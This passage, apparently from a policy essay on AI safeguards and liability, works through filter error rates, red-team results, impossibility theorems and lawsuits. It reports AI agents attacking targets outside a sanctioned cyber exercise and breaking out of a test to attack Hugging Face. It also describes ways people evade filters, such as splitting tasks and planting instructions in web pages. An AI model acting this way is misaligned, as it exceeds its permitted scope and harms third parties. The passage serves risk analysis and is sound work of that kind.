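A person can also divide a harmful project into tasks that each look like ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues list this among the ways people still get harmful help from models. A developer can look for patterns across one customer's requests, but it loses the pattern if the customer opens several accounts, and it cannot see requests the customer makes to competitors. Developers could see more by pooling information about suspicious customers, but they would then be sharing private conversations, most of them innocent.

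### Filtering a billion requests

Harmful requests are also rare, which makes them hard to pick out even with an accurate filter. Suppose a model receives 1 billion requests, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

Harmful requests missed: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

Harmless requests blocked: 999,990,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1 million

Share of alarms that are correct: 9,900 ÷ (9,900 + 999,990) ≈ 1%

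The filter correctly allows 99.9% of harmless requests, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one, so about 99 in every 100 requests it flags are harmless. A developer that reported every flagged customer to the police would mostly report innocent people.

Human reviewers could correct many of these mistakes if they had time. Checking every alarm would take about 34,000 hours at two minutes each. Seventeen full-time staff could check them all if the billion requests arrived over a year, but if the requests arrived in one day, the company would need more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

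A filter usually gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which to block. The table shows what might happen at three thresholds. The middle row repeats the example above, and the other two use invented error rates.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
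| Middle | 99% | 100 | 1 million | 1% |
| Strict | 99.9% | 10 | 10 million | 0.1% |

No threshold stops every harmful request without blocking some harmless ones. Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one blocks 1,000 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one stopped, and moving from the middle one to the strict one blocks 100,000 more for each. The strict threshold might be worth it if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, but hardly if they concern insults.

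A developer needs a better filter to reduce both errors at once. One example is Anthropic's two-stage design. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a first filter that uses little compute sent about 10% of traffic to a stronger second filter. The first filter can raise many false alarms because it never refuses anyone.

Suppose the first filter catches 99.5% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones. The second catches 99.5% of the harmful requests it receives and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Together they still catch 99% of the harmful requests, but they block only about 100,000 harmless ones instead of 1 million. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the second filter is more likely to flag a harmless request if the first one did.

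Developers can measure a filter's false alarms much more easily than its misses. Anthropic measured how often its newest filters refused harmless requests over a month of real traffic. Developers can't count misses this way, because a harmful request that gets past the filter looks like a harmless one in the logs. They have to estimate misses by paying people to attack the system.

### How well current safeguards work

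The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing. The UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that testers could still find a way past the safeguards of every system. It also reports that the time they needed to find one generally rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, an increase of about 40-fold.

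Anthropic's figures also support this. In its tests, the company counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the company's earlier filters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports only one in 198,000 attempts on the newest system.

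That is encouraging, but one discovery is too few to estimate a rate reliably. At the earlier rate, attackers would have found three to four weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attackers found no single method that worked on all eight questions at full detail, but experts working outside the paid programme did find general methods against an intermediate version, after substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

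Attackers can also plant instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. Bengio and colleagues show that the success rates developers reported for these attacks fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high. They say engineers usually respond by combining several imperfect safeguards, so that an attacker has to get past all of them.

### What testing can prove

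Before releasing a model, testers can try only a tiny share of the requests that customers will make. Suppose they try 10,000 and the model fails on none. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean result would be:

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 5%

The testers can therefore be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, but not that it is much lower. At that rate, a billion requests would produce 300,000 failures. To be equally confident of fewer than 100 failures in a billion requests, the testers would need to run about 30 million tests without a failure.

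Even that assumes the tests resemble real use. Attackers deliberately search for requests that nobody tested, and honest customers find uses that nobody imagined.

It takes far fewer tests to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute tested an OpenAI model before its public release. The testers asked it to complete a cybersecurity exercise in which another AI model simulated every target, so that nothing real could be damaged. They switched off the filters meant to block unauthorised hacking to see what the model would attempt. The model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

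This was useful evidence that OpenAI needed safeguards against such behaviour. But if the model had behaved perfectly, the institute could not have concluded that it would behave that way on a real network with different tools and a longer task.

### Deployers change the setting

A deployer can make a tested model dangerous without altering it. Suppose a developer discloses that its model leaves an important detail out of 1 in every 200 medical summaries. A hospital uses the model to write 100,000 summaries a year, so about 500 omit an important detail. If doctors compare each summary with the original notes and catch 90% of the omissions, about 50 get through, but if the hospital drops the comparison to save time, all 500 get through.

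The hospital might keep the comparison and still lose much of its benefit. Bengio and colleagues describe automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system more than they should. If the doctors came to rely on the model and caught only half of the omissions, they would miss 250.

In the EU Code, the European Commission says that a risk assessment should cover the software that customers may build the model into, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee it. A developer can foresee that hospitals will use its model to summarise notes, but not how each hospital will arrange its doctors' working day. The same few models are also used in banks, schools and government offices, and Bengio and colleagues warn that one fault in a widely used model can spread to every product that depends on it.

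### Released weights cannot be recalled

If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can quickly repair a filter, close a criminal's account or withdraw the model. The developer gives up these powers when it publishes the weights for anyone to download. Websites that host the files can remove them, which stops many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using and sharing it. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor how they use the model.

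Publishing a model's weights lets a hospital run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. It also lets researchers without much money study the model or adapt it to a neglected language. If the model is too weak to do serious damage, these benefits may easily outweigh the risk.

The most useful precautions come before release. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data protected a model against later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Until it publishes the weights, a developer can also give access to gradually larger groups and stop if it finds a problem.

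Open models also limit what the developers of closed models can prevent. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds and nobody restricts open models, a developer that withholds a dangerous ability from its closed model may delay the ability's spread by only a few months. Thieves could shorten the delay by stealing the closed model's weights, although no such theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025.

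### A rival may supply what one company refuses

An attacker needs only one model that will help. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions to measure the cost of making each one reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300.

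An attacker who could use any of the four systems would choose one of the last two, so Anthropic could double its spending on safeguards without making that attacker's task any harder. If the developers of the two weaker systems made them as secure as the others, attacks would become harder for every attacker. FAR.AI therefore proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use in their products.

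A single developer's refusal still matters when its model can do something no rival's can, such as a new model that is unusually good at hacking. Refusal may also deter people who lack the skill or patience to look elsewhere. But once several models have the same ability, the public's protection depends heavily on the weakest safeguards among them. A developer can then truthfully report that its own model adds little risk, even if someone uses that model to cause harm.

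### What the impossibility theorems prove

Computer scientists have proved that some safeguards can never be perfect. Their theorems are easy to misread as proof that safeguards do not work.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that a filter can block every forbidden output and let every permitted one through if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it is forbidden. They assume that the model could produce any finite text and that the filter is a computer program that always reaches a verdict.

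A filter can enforce a list of banned phrases without error by searching the text, but no algorithm can do the same for a rule against programs that do harm. For example, a program might run a long calculation and delete a hospital's records if the calculation ever finishes. To judge that program, the filter would have to determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Every filter for such a rule misjudges infinitely many texts, and one that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

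Those errors are spread over an infinite number of possible texts, most of which people will never ask for. A real model's answers also have a maximum length, so it can produce only a finite number of texts. A perfect filter for those texts exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of ordinary use, some filter blocks every forbidden text while wrongly blocking permitted ones as rarely as desired, so their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate.

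A low average error is less reassuring when someone is trying to cause harm. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound for the expected loss per use: the chance that the user is an attacker, times the chance that the attacker succeeds, times the loss from a success. In the earlier example, 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and 1% of those get through. If each success caused $1 million in damage, the expected loss would be:

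0.00001 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $0.10 per request

That is $100 million over a billion requests, even though the filter judges 99.9% of them correctly.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's inner workings. The model has enough time to uncover a hidden instruction, and the filter does not. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles take a minimum amount of computation to solve. The paper also proves a related limit on filters that check answers. This limit holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, provided that judging whether an answer is harmful is itself hard.

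Ball and colleagues conclude that outside filters alone cannot make AI safe, and that the model itself needs good judgment. They acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. The proof shows that some possible models would defeat such filters, not that the models now on sale would. It also does not directly cover Anthropic's newest filters, which read the model's internal activity. Those filters may still be beatable, but engineers can sometimes get around a theorem this way, by changing one of the conditions it depends on.

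Similar limits apply to alignment. No general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will always behave well. Engineers can still prove that a particular system has a specific property, as they have for the core of an operating system.

Amer and colleagues also identify a kind of safeguard that can block a harm without error. If a hospital's database checks every command and refuses all deletions, a program cannot delete the hospital's records, even though nobody can always predict from the program's text whether it will try. This works when the harm is a specific action that someone can observe and stop, but not when the action is ordinary, such as sending a message, and the harm comes from the message's content.

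*BarrierSteer* (2026), which describes a way of steering a model away from unsafe answers, gives a more practical reason to expect failures. No safeguard that learns from examples can cover every case, because examples of unsafe behaviour are finite and the range of possible answers is enormous. The paper still defends such safeguards as useful, and the results of Anthropic's filters support that view. Similarly, antivirus programs stop a great many computer viruses even though, as Amer and colleagues recall, an older proof shows that no algorithm can identify every one.

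A developer should therefore never promise that its model will not produce harmful output. It should give an error rate, as Amer and colleagues recommend, and state what kind of use and attacker it assumed.

### Who is best placed to prevent each harm

It makes sense to give each preventive task to whoever can foresee the danger and act on it at a reasonable cost. The table sorts some typical harms on that basis. Who must pay when prevention fails is a separate legal question.

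| Harm | Best placed to prevent it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a weapon | Developer | Train the model to refuse, filter requests, limit access |
| Thieves steal the weights | Developer | Guard the servers and restrict which staff can reach them |
| A faulty summary leads to the wrong treatment | Deployer | Have a doctor check it against the original notes |
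| An agent makes a payment its owner did not want | Deployer or user | Set a spending limit and require approval above it |
| Someone orders genetic material for a dangerous virus | Government | Require suppliers to screen orders and customers |
| A criminal clones a voice to request a bank transfer | Developers, banks and customers together | Mark synthetic audio, delay unusual payments, call back to check |
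| People strip the safeguards from a downloadable model | Developers, hosting sites and governments together | Test before release, take down modified copies, agree common rules |
| A criminal spreads a project over several companies' models | Developers and police together | Share warnings about suspicious accounts |

Users can prevent only the harms they can recognise. Someone who lets an agent shop online can set a spending limit, but a man in crisis may be unable to notice that his chatbot is encouraging his despair. The developer therefore has to take more of the responsibility for preventing that harm.

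The developer also has some work to do in the rows that name somebody else. The hospital will not know to check for omissions unless the developer reports them. The EU Code asks developers to cooperate with the businesses that license, modify or build on their models. Yet Bengio and colleagues find that developers and these businesses share too little information to establish which risks are most likely or would have the largest effects.

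Dividing the work of preventing harm can create a risk, because each party may rely on the others. Suppose an attack has to get past a developer, a deployer and a bank, and each independently stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. Only 1 attack in 1,000 succeeds. If each relaxes because the other two are there, and stops only 50%, then 1 in 8 succeeds, which is 125 times as many.

### The case for societal resilience

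Some attacks will succeed whatever developers do, so how much damage they cause also matters. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand a shock, keep essential services running, recover and adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks today and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models and keeping them out of the wrong hands will be enough. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* made a similar case in 2024, when most proposals focused on controlling what models could do and who could use them.

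In the payroll attack, for example, employers can make a break-in less likely by requiring a second proof of identity at login. They can also separate their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, and keep backups offline. If the attack costs $1 billion because employers take 30 days to restore their systems, and the damage is proportional to that time, backups that let them recover in 3 days would reduce it to $100 million.

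These measures work equally well whether an attacker uses a closed model, a downloaded one, a stolen one or no model at all. They also help when developers have failed to foresee the attack. Resilience is therefore the best protection when a rival developer has weak safeguards. A payroll company, for example, can restore its records from backups whichever model the criminal used.

Kapoor and colleagues want work on safer models to continue, with alignment as one part of a broad set of defences. They also argue that institutions need serious reform to remain a source of stability.

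However, a society cannot recover from every harm the way a company restores its files, because some harms kill people. If the number of infections in an outbreak doubles every three days, it grows 32-fold in 15 days and 1,024-fold in 30. Monitoring that detects the outbreak on day 15 is very valuable, but some people will already be ill, and there may be no vaccine. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that attackers already have the advantage over defenders in biology and that AI may increase it.

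There is also little evidence that resilience measures work against AI risks. Bengio and colleagues found that many are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation. Some could backfire, because attackers can also use tools that help defenders find software flaws. The people who pay for resilience are often not those who profit from the models. A small employer that buys backups because of AI-assisted attacks is bearing a cost that the developer helped create.

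Public funding has been modest. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems totaled at most £4 million, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that sum also covers other causes.

Society should rely most on resilience where harm is frequent and repairable, as with fraud and most cyberattacks. Where a single failure could kill thousands of people, society should rely mainly on preventing that failure, which the developer is often best able to do.

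### Unable or unwilling?

A developer cannot stop every misuse of a model it has released, but it does choose whether to release it. The EU Code requires signatories to find the systemic risks acceptable before they put a model on the market. If the risks are not acceptable, signatories must add safeguards and assess the model again. Companies have accepted the same principle in their own frameworks. According to a summary by Bengio and colleagues in early 2026, Meta's framework barred the company from releasing a model that reached its "high" risk level and required it to stop development at "critical". OpenAI's also included a halt at its highest level until adequate safeguards were in place.

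Restricting access can prevent more harm than improving a filter. Suppose 1 customer in 10,000 would use the hacking-capable model for crime. If the company sells it to a million customers, it should expect about 100 criminals among them. If it sells only to 200 security teams, the chance of having even one is about 2%, even without background checks. But the company would lose most of its sales, and many honest businesses would have to go without a useful tool.

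Delaying a model's release can also help, if defenders use the time. Suppose the model has found 1,000 flaws in popular software, and the software's makers repair 30% of the remaining flaws each month. After three months, 343 are left (1,000 × 0.7^3), so releasing the model at that point gives criminals about a third as many targets as releasing it immediately. If a rival releases an equally capable model after one month, criminals can use that one while 700 flaws remain, and the other two months of delay help much less.

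Competition makes restraint more expensive and sometimes less effective. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. That risk is a reason for common rules and may even justify a particular release, but the company can still choose to delay.

A risk disclosure should separate the harms a developer cannot prevent from the risks it chooses to take. For example, a company could write that it cannot detect every criminal with stolen identity papers. It should state separately that it chose to sell to a million customers rather than 200, and give its reasons. Engineers can then check the claim about detection, and the people who would bear the risk can dispute the decision to sell so widely.

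## How much prevention is owed, and who answers for the harm that remains

If the hypothetical company sells its hacking-capable model to a million customers, it can expect about 100 criminals among them. Ordinary negligence law requires it to take reasonable care, but not to spend without limit on stopping them. An American judge once explained reasonable care with a formula simple enough to apply to AI safeguards.

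### The Learned Hand test

In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had worked on its mooring lines. The barge drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. It sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had stayed, he could have noticed the leak and called for pumps, so the court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

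In a 1947 opinion, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Hand thought it fair to expect a barge's owner to keep an attendant on board during working hours, since the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic.

Most safeguards lower a probability without removing it, so the reduction is what counts. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000:

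(0.001 − 0.00025) × $1 billion = $750,000 a year

Reasonable care requires this safeguard if it costs $500,000 a year, but this harm alone does not justify requiring it at $5 million a year. If the loss would be $10 billion, the safeguard avoids an expected $7.5 million a year and is worth buying at either price.

A developer can easily misjudge what a safeguard costs and saves. If the same safeguard also prevents $5 million of ordinary fraud each year, the company should buy it even at the higher price. The company should also count losses from refused requests and late releases against the safeguard, and it should judge each safeguard separately. A package that costs $600,000 and saves $750,000 looks reasonable, but one part might cost $100,000 and save $700,000, while the rest costs $500,000 and saves only $50,000.

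Jurors rarely see the formula. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, so they can weigh the same factors without numbers.

### Where the calculation strains

The example assumes that somebody knows the probability. The hypothetical company estimated that its safeguards save between $540,000 and $28.8 million a year. If they cost $5 million, they fail the test at the low figure and easily pass at the high one. But if those were the only two possibilities, a 16% chance that the high figure is right would be enough to justify the spending:

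0.16 × $28.8 million + 0.84 × $540,000 ≈ $5.1 million

So a developer cannot excuse itself by pointing to its lowest estimate.

Counting deaths raises the figures quickly. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, an attack that killed 50,000 people would be a $650 billion loss, and cutting its yearly chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000 would be worth about $488 million a year. Some people reject putting any price on preventing a death, and even those who accept one will struggle to apply it to a catastrophe that leaves nobody to compensate.

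When a decision cannot be undone, waiting to learn more has value. Suppose publishing a model's weights now instead of in a year would bring $50 million in benefits, but there is a 5% chance that research during the year will reveal a way to use the model that would cause $2 billion in damage once criminals have the weights. Waiting avoids an expected loss of $100 million, twice what it costs. A developer that sells access through its own servers has less reason to wait, because it can withdraw the model if research reveals such a use.

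The Hand test also works badly when the loss exceeds the developer's assets. A developer with $2 billion in assets can't cover the damage from a $10 billion attack. The safeguard in the example would save society $7.5 million a year, but it would save the company at most 0.00075 × $2 billion, or $1.5 million a year. If the company cared only about its own liability, it would refuse to pay $5 million for a safeguard that the test requires. A court could find the company negligent after an attack but could not collect the remaining $8 billion.

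American nuclear operators face the same problem. Each buys insurance for its own plant, and the law requires all of them to contribute to a common pool after a large accident at any plant. If 15 AI developers each had to contribute up to $1 billion, victims could draw on up to $15 billion. The developers would also have a reason to complain about a careless rival, though each might take slightly less care because the others would help pay for its accidents.

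Compensation comes only after the harm, which is a serious drawback when the harm is a catastrophe. AI executives have said that their technology could threaten humanity's survival, but Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt whether these statements would let anyone sue before a catastrophe happens.

### Other standards of care

The table applies the Hand test and four alternatives to the $5 million safeguard against a $1 billion loss.

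| Standard | Must the company buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|
| Hand test | No, on this harm alone |
| Acceptance criteria in the EU Code | Yes, if the company has set its limit at, say, 1 in 2,000 a year |
| Precautionary principle | Probably, if the harm is irreversible and the evidence is too thin to trust the estimate |
| "As low as reasonably practicable" | Yes, if it must spend up to ten times the benefit; no, if only twice |
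| Strict liability | It may choose, but it pays for the harm either way |

Under the EU Code, the more serious a risk is, the more closely a company must examine and document it. Each signatory writes and justifies criteria for which risks it will accept. If a model fails the criteria, the European Commission requires the company to take whatever steps are necessary, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The rule covers developing a model and using it internally as well as selling it.

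A limit set in advance is harder to argue away once the model is finished and customers are waiting. But it doesn't account for cost. With a limit of 1 in 2,000, the company must buy the $5 million safeguard, which reduces the risk to 1 in 4,000. It could then ignore a $10,000 measure that would halve the risk again, even though the measure would prevent $125,000 in expected harm a year. The company also chooses the limit itself, and under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

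Governments adopted a well-known version of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. It holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Asbestos shows the principle's appeal, because some workers' relatives had already inhaled the dust by the time scientists agreed that it endangered them. The principle is less helpful when caution is also risky, as when withholding a model that can hack would keep it from defenders who need it. The EU Code invokes the principle mainly to make companies consider where current trends lead, even when the data are incomplete.

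British safety law often requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if it can prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In evidence about the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the safety regulator suggested spending up to twice the benefit for low risks to the public and up to ten times for high ones. Ten times $750,000 is $7.5 million, so the $5 million safeguard would be required at the higher multiplier. This approach suits AI because developers' estimates are so unreliable, and because the company that knows most has to justify doing less. But it can waste money if nobody agrees on the multiplier.

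Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. After the developer buys the safeguard, an annual 1 in 4,000 chance of a $1 billion loss remains, which averages $250,000 a year. A developer that meets the Hand test would owe victims nothing for that loss, but strict liability would make it pay in full, which gives it a reason to consider whether the model is worth releasing at all. Strict liability also spares courts from examining every precaution, which helps when only the developer has the data. But it achieves little against a company that cannot pay, and it may discourage products that mostly benefit other people.

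American courts apply strict liability to some dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to defective products. The original New York bill's ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" is much closer to negligence, because it depends on whether the risk is unreasonable, although the Future of Privacy Forum called it strict liability.

British nuclear regulators combine two of these approaches. They treat some risks as too high whatever it costs to reduce them, and below that limit the operator must still reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This combination would suit catastrophic AI risks better than the Hand test alone, which is good enough for frequent, repairable harms such as minor fraud.

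### When a rival drops its safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to do this only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

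The Hand test gives such clauses some support. Suppose a careless rival releases a model, and 80% of attackers would switch to it if OpenAI's model refused to help them. A safeguard that used to prevent $750,000 of harm a year would then prevent only $150,000, so it would no longer be worth its $500,000 cost.

But this reasoning applies only to harms that attackers could cause by switching to a rival's model. If a developer's own agent breaks out of a test, or its chatbot encourages a teenager's despair, a rival's poor safeguards make no difference to the victim. A developer could also keep a promise to stay more protective than a rival while sharply weakening its own safeguards. If the rival's filter stops 50% of attacks, the developer could let its own drop from 99% to 51%.

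Common practice does not settle what is reasonable either. In 1928, two barges carrying coal sank in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and most tug companies did not supply them. Hand's court held the tugs' owner responsible anyway. Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

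A developer that wants such a clause should therefore limit it to harms for which attackers have a real alternative. It should also publish its evidence that the alternative exists, and restore the safeguard if the rival improves its own.

### A warning does not replace a repair

Suppose a company tells the public that its chatbot sometimes encourages users in crisis to harm themselves, but does not change the chatbot. Whether the disclosure protects the company depends on which legal claim a victim brings.

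A negligence claim concerns the company's conduct, such as whether it tested long conversations or ignored its own staff's concerns. A design-defect claim concerns the product. The victim might argue that the chatbot is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the company could have used a reasonable, safer design. A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the company told people. The Florida Attorney General made all three claims separately when suing OpenAI in June 2026, so even a perfect warning would address only part of the case.

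A good warning can defeat a failure-to-warn claim. In Florida, for example, a person who did not read the warning or already knew the danger generally loses such a claim. But a warning rarely excuses a company for leaving a hazard it could have removed cheaply, because people overlook warnings, forget them or are in no state to follow them.

Suppose a chatbot feature causes 20 serious injuries a year, each costing $1 million. A $50,000 warning prevents two of them. A $1 million redesign would prevent about 16 of the remaining 18. The warning was worth giving, but the redesign is still worth making because it would avoid about $16 million in harm for $1 million. The American Law Institute's influential summary of product liability law likewise holds that a company that can reasonably design a risk out of a product should do that instead of warning about it.

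Warnings matter more when a problem has no affordable fix, as when chemists cannot remove a medicine's side effect, or when only a hospital's doctors can catch what a model leaves out.

Warnings do the least for people who never see them. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI for design defect and failure to warn, among other claims, according to Courthouse News. They allege that the chatbot fed his delusions of conspiracies against him. Even if OpenAI had shown him a clear warning in every conversation, his mother would not have seen it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the case over Soelberg's death while the state court deals with the case over his mother's. The ruling was procedural and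 does not show whether either estate will win.

### The states' suits and the Garcia ruling

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. The main charge, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. With Florida's earlier suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims.

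According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It also said it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. OpenAI is right that no safeguard stops every harm, but a court applying the Hand test would need to know whether a better protection was available at a reasonable cost when the harm occurred. Being ahead of the industry is not a complete defense either, because a court can find that a whole industry's precautions are inadequate, as it did in the tug case.

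Honest disclosure would help OpenAI more against the charge of deception, which depends on what it told the public. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. If a court counted 10,000 violations, the penalties could reach $100 million, which is 100 times California's maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as evidence that courts are extending product liability to AI systems based on their design.

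The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the absence of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also found that the company had a duty of care because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but she was not prepared to treat them as speech at that stage.

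The ruling is a limited precedent because the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before a jury decided whether the app was defective. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early victories like this may give plaintiffs false hope, or that such lawsuits may eventually destroy the AI industry. Neither outcome is close. A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

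### Can candour be used against a company?

Lawyers have good reason to fear that honest disclosures will become evidence. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October suits cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. The Florida Attorney General argues that OpenAI's leaders acknowledged that their technology might cause human extinction and released ChatGPT anyway.

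The *Wagon Mound* case established that foreseeing one kind of damage does not make a company liable for a different kind. So a warning about extinction is poor evidence that OpenAI foresaw a chatbot giving a teenager advice on self-harm. A test result showing that the chatbot gave such advice would be much better evidence.

Writing down a Hand calculation can also backfire. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found in experiments with mock jurors that they tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed safety against cost before selling a dangerous product. Jurors may think this weighing is callous, even though an economist would consider it careful.

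Even so, silence is often the worse choice. A company that publishes nothing still has emails and test logs, and a court can order it to hand them over. If it concealed a danger, victims may also be able to claim deception on top of their original claim. Disclosure can also reduce the number of victims. Suppose each injury leads to a $10 million claim. If the company says nothing, ten people are injured and 40% win, which costs $40 million. If it publishes the danger, victims can prove their cases more easily and 50% win, but only six are injured, so the cost falls to $30 million. But if publication prevents only one injury, nine claims at 50% cost $45 million, which is more than saying nothing.

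Legislators could reduce that conflict. Federal courts already bar plaintiffs from using evidence that a company made its product safer after an accident to prove the company was at fault, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. A similar rule could bar plaintiffs from using the fact that a developer promptly reported an incident to prove fault, while still letting them use the facts of the incident itself. Protecting whole risk assessments would go too far, since victims may have no other evidence of what the company knew.

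### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

EU countries are due to apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. The company cannot exclude this liability in its terms of use. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

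Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. A payroll company that loses $1 billion in a cyberattack therefore cannot claim, but a user may have a case if a chatbot makes their depression worse. This coverage is nearly the reverse of the American definition of catastrophic risk. The company would have to rely on contract or on national negligence law, which still differs between countries because the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

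A developer has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was on the market or under the developer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so ignoring published research or avoiding a test does not help a developer. Member states may remove the defence for some types of product.

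Disclosure by one company narrows this defence for every developer. After OpenAI described how its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, no developer could convincingly say that nobody could have known about such behaviour. The defence also covers only undiscoverable defects, so it excludes those that engineers know about but cannot fix, such as AI agents' weakness to instructions planted in web pages. A developer sued over such an attack would have to argue instead that its product was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

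### Dividing the bill

Suppose a hospital stops checking an AI model's medical summaries, one of them omits an allergy, and a patient suffers an injury that leads to $1 million in damages. If the developer had disclosed how often the model's summaries leave things out, a jury might assign 80% of the fault to the hospital and 20% to the developer. If the developer had hidden the rate, the jury might reverse those shares.

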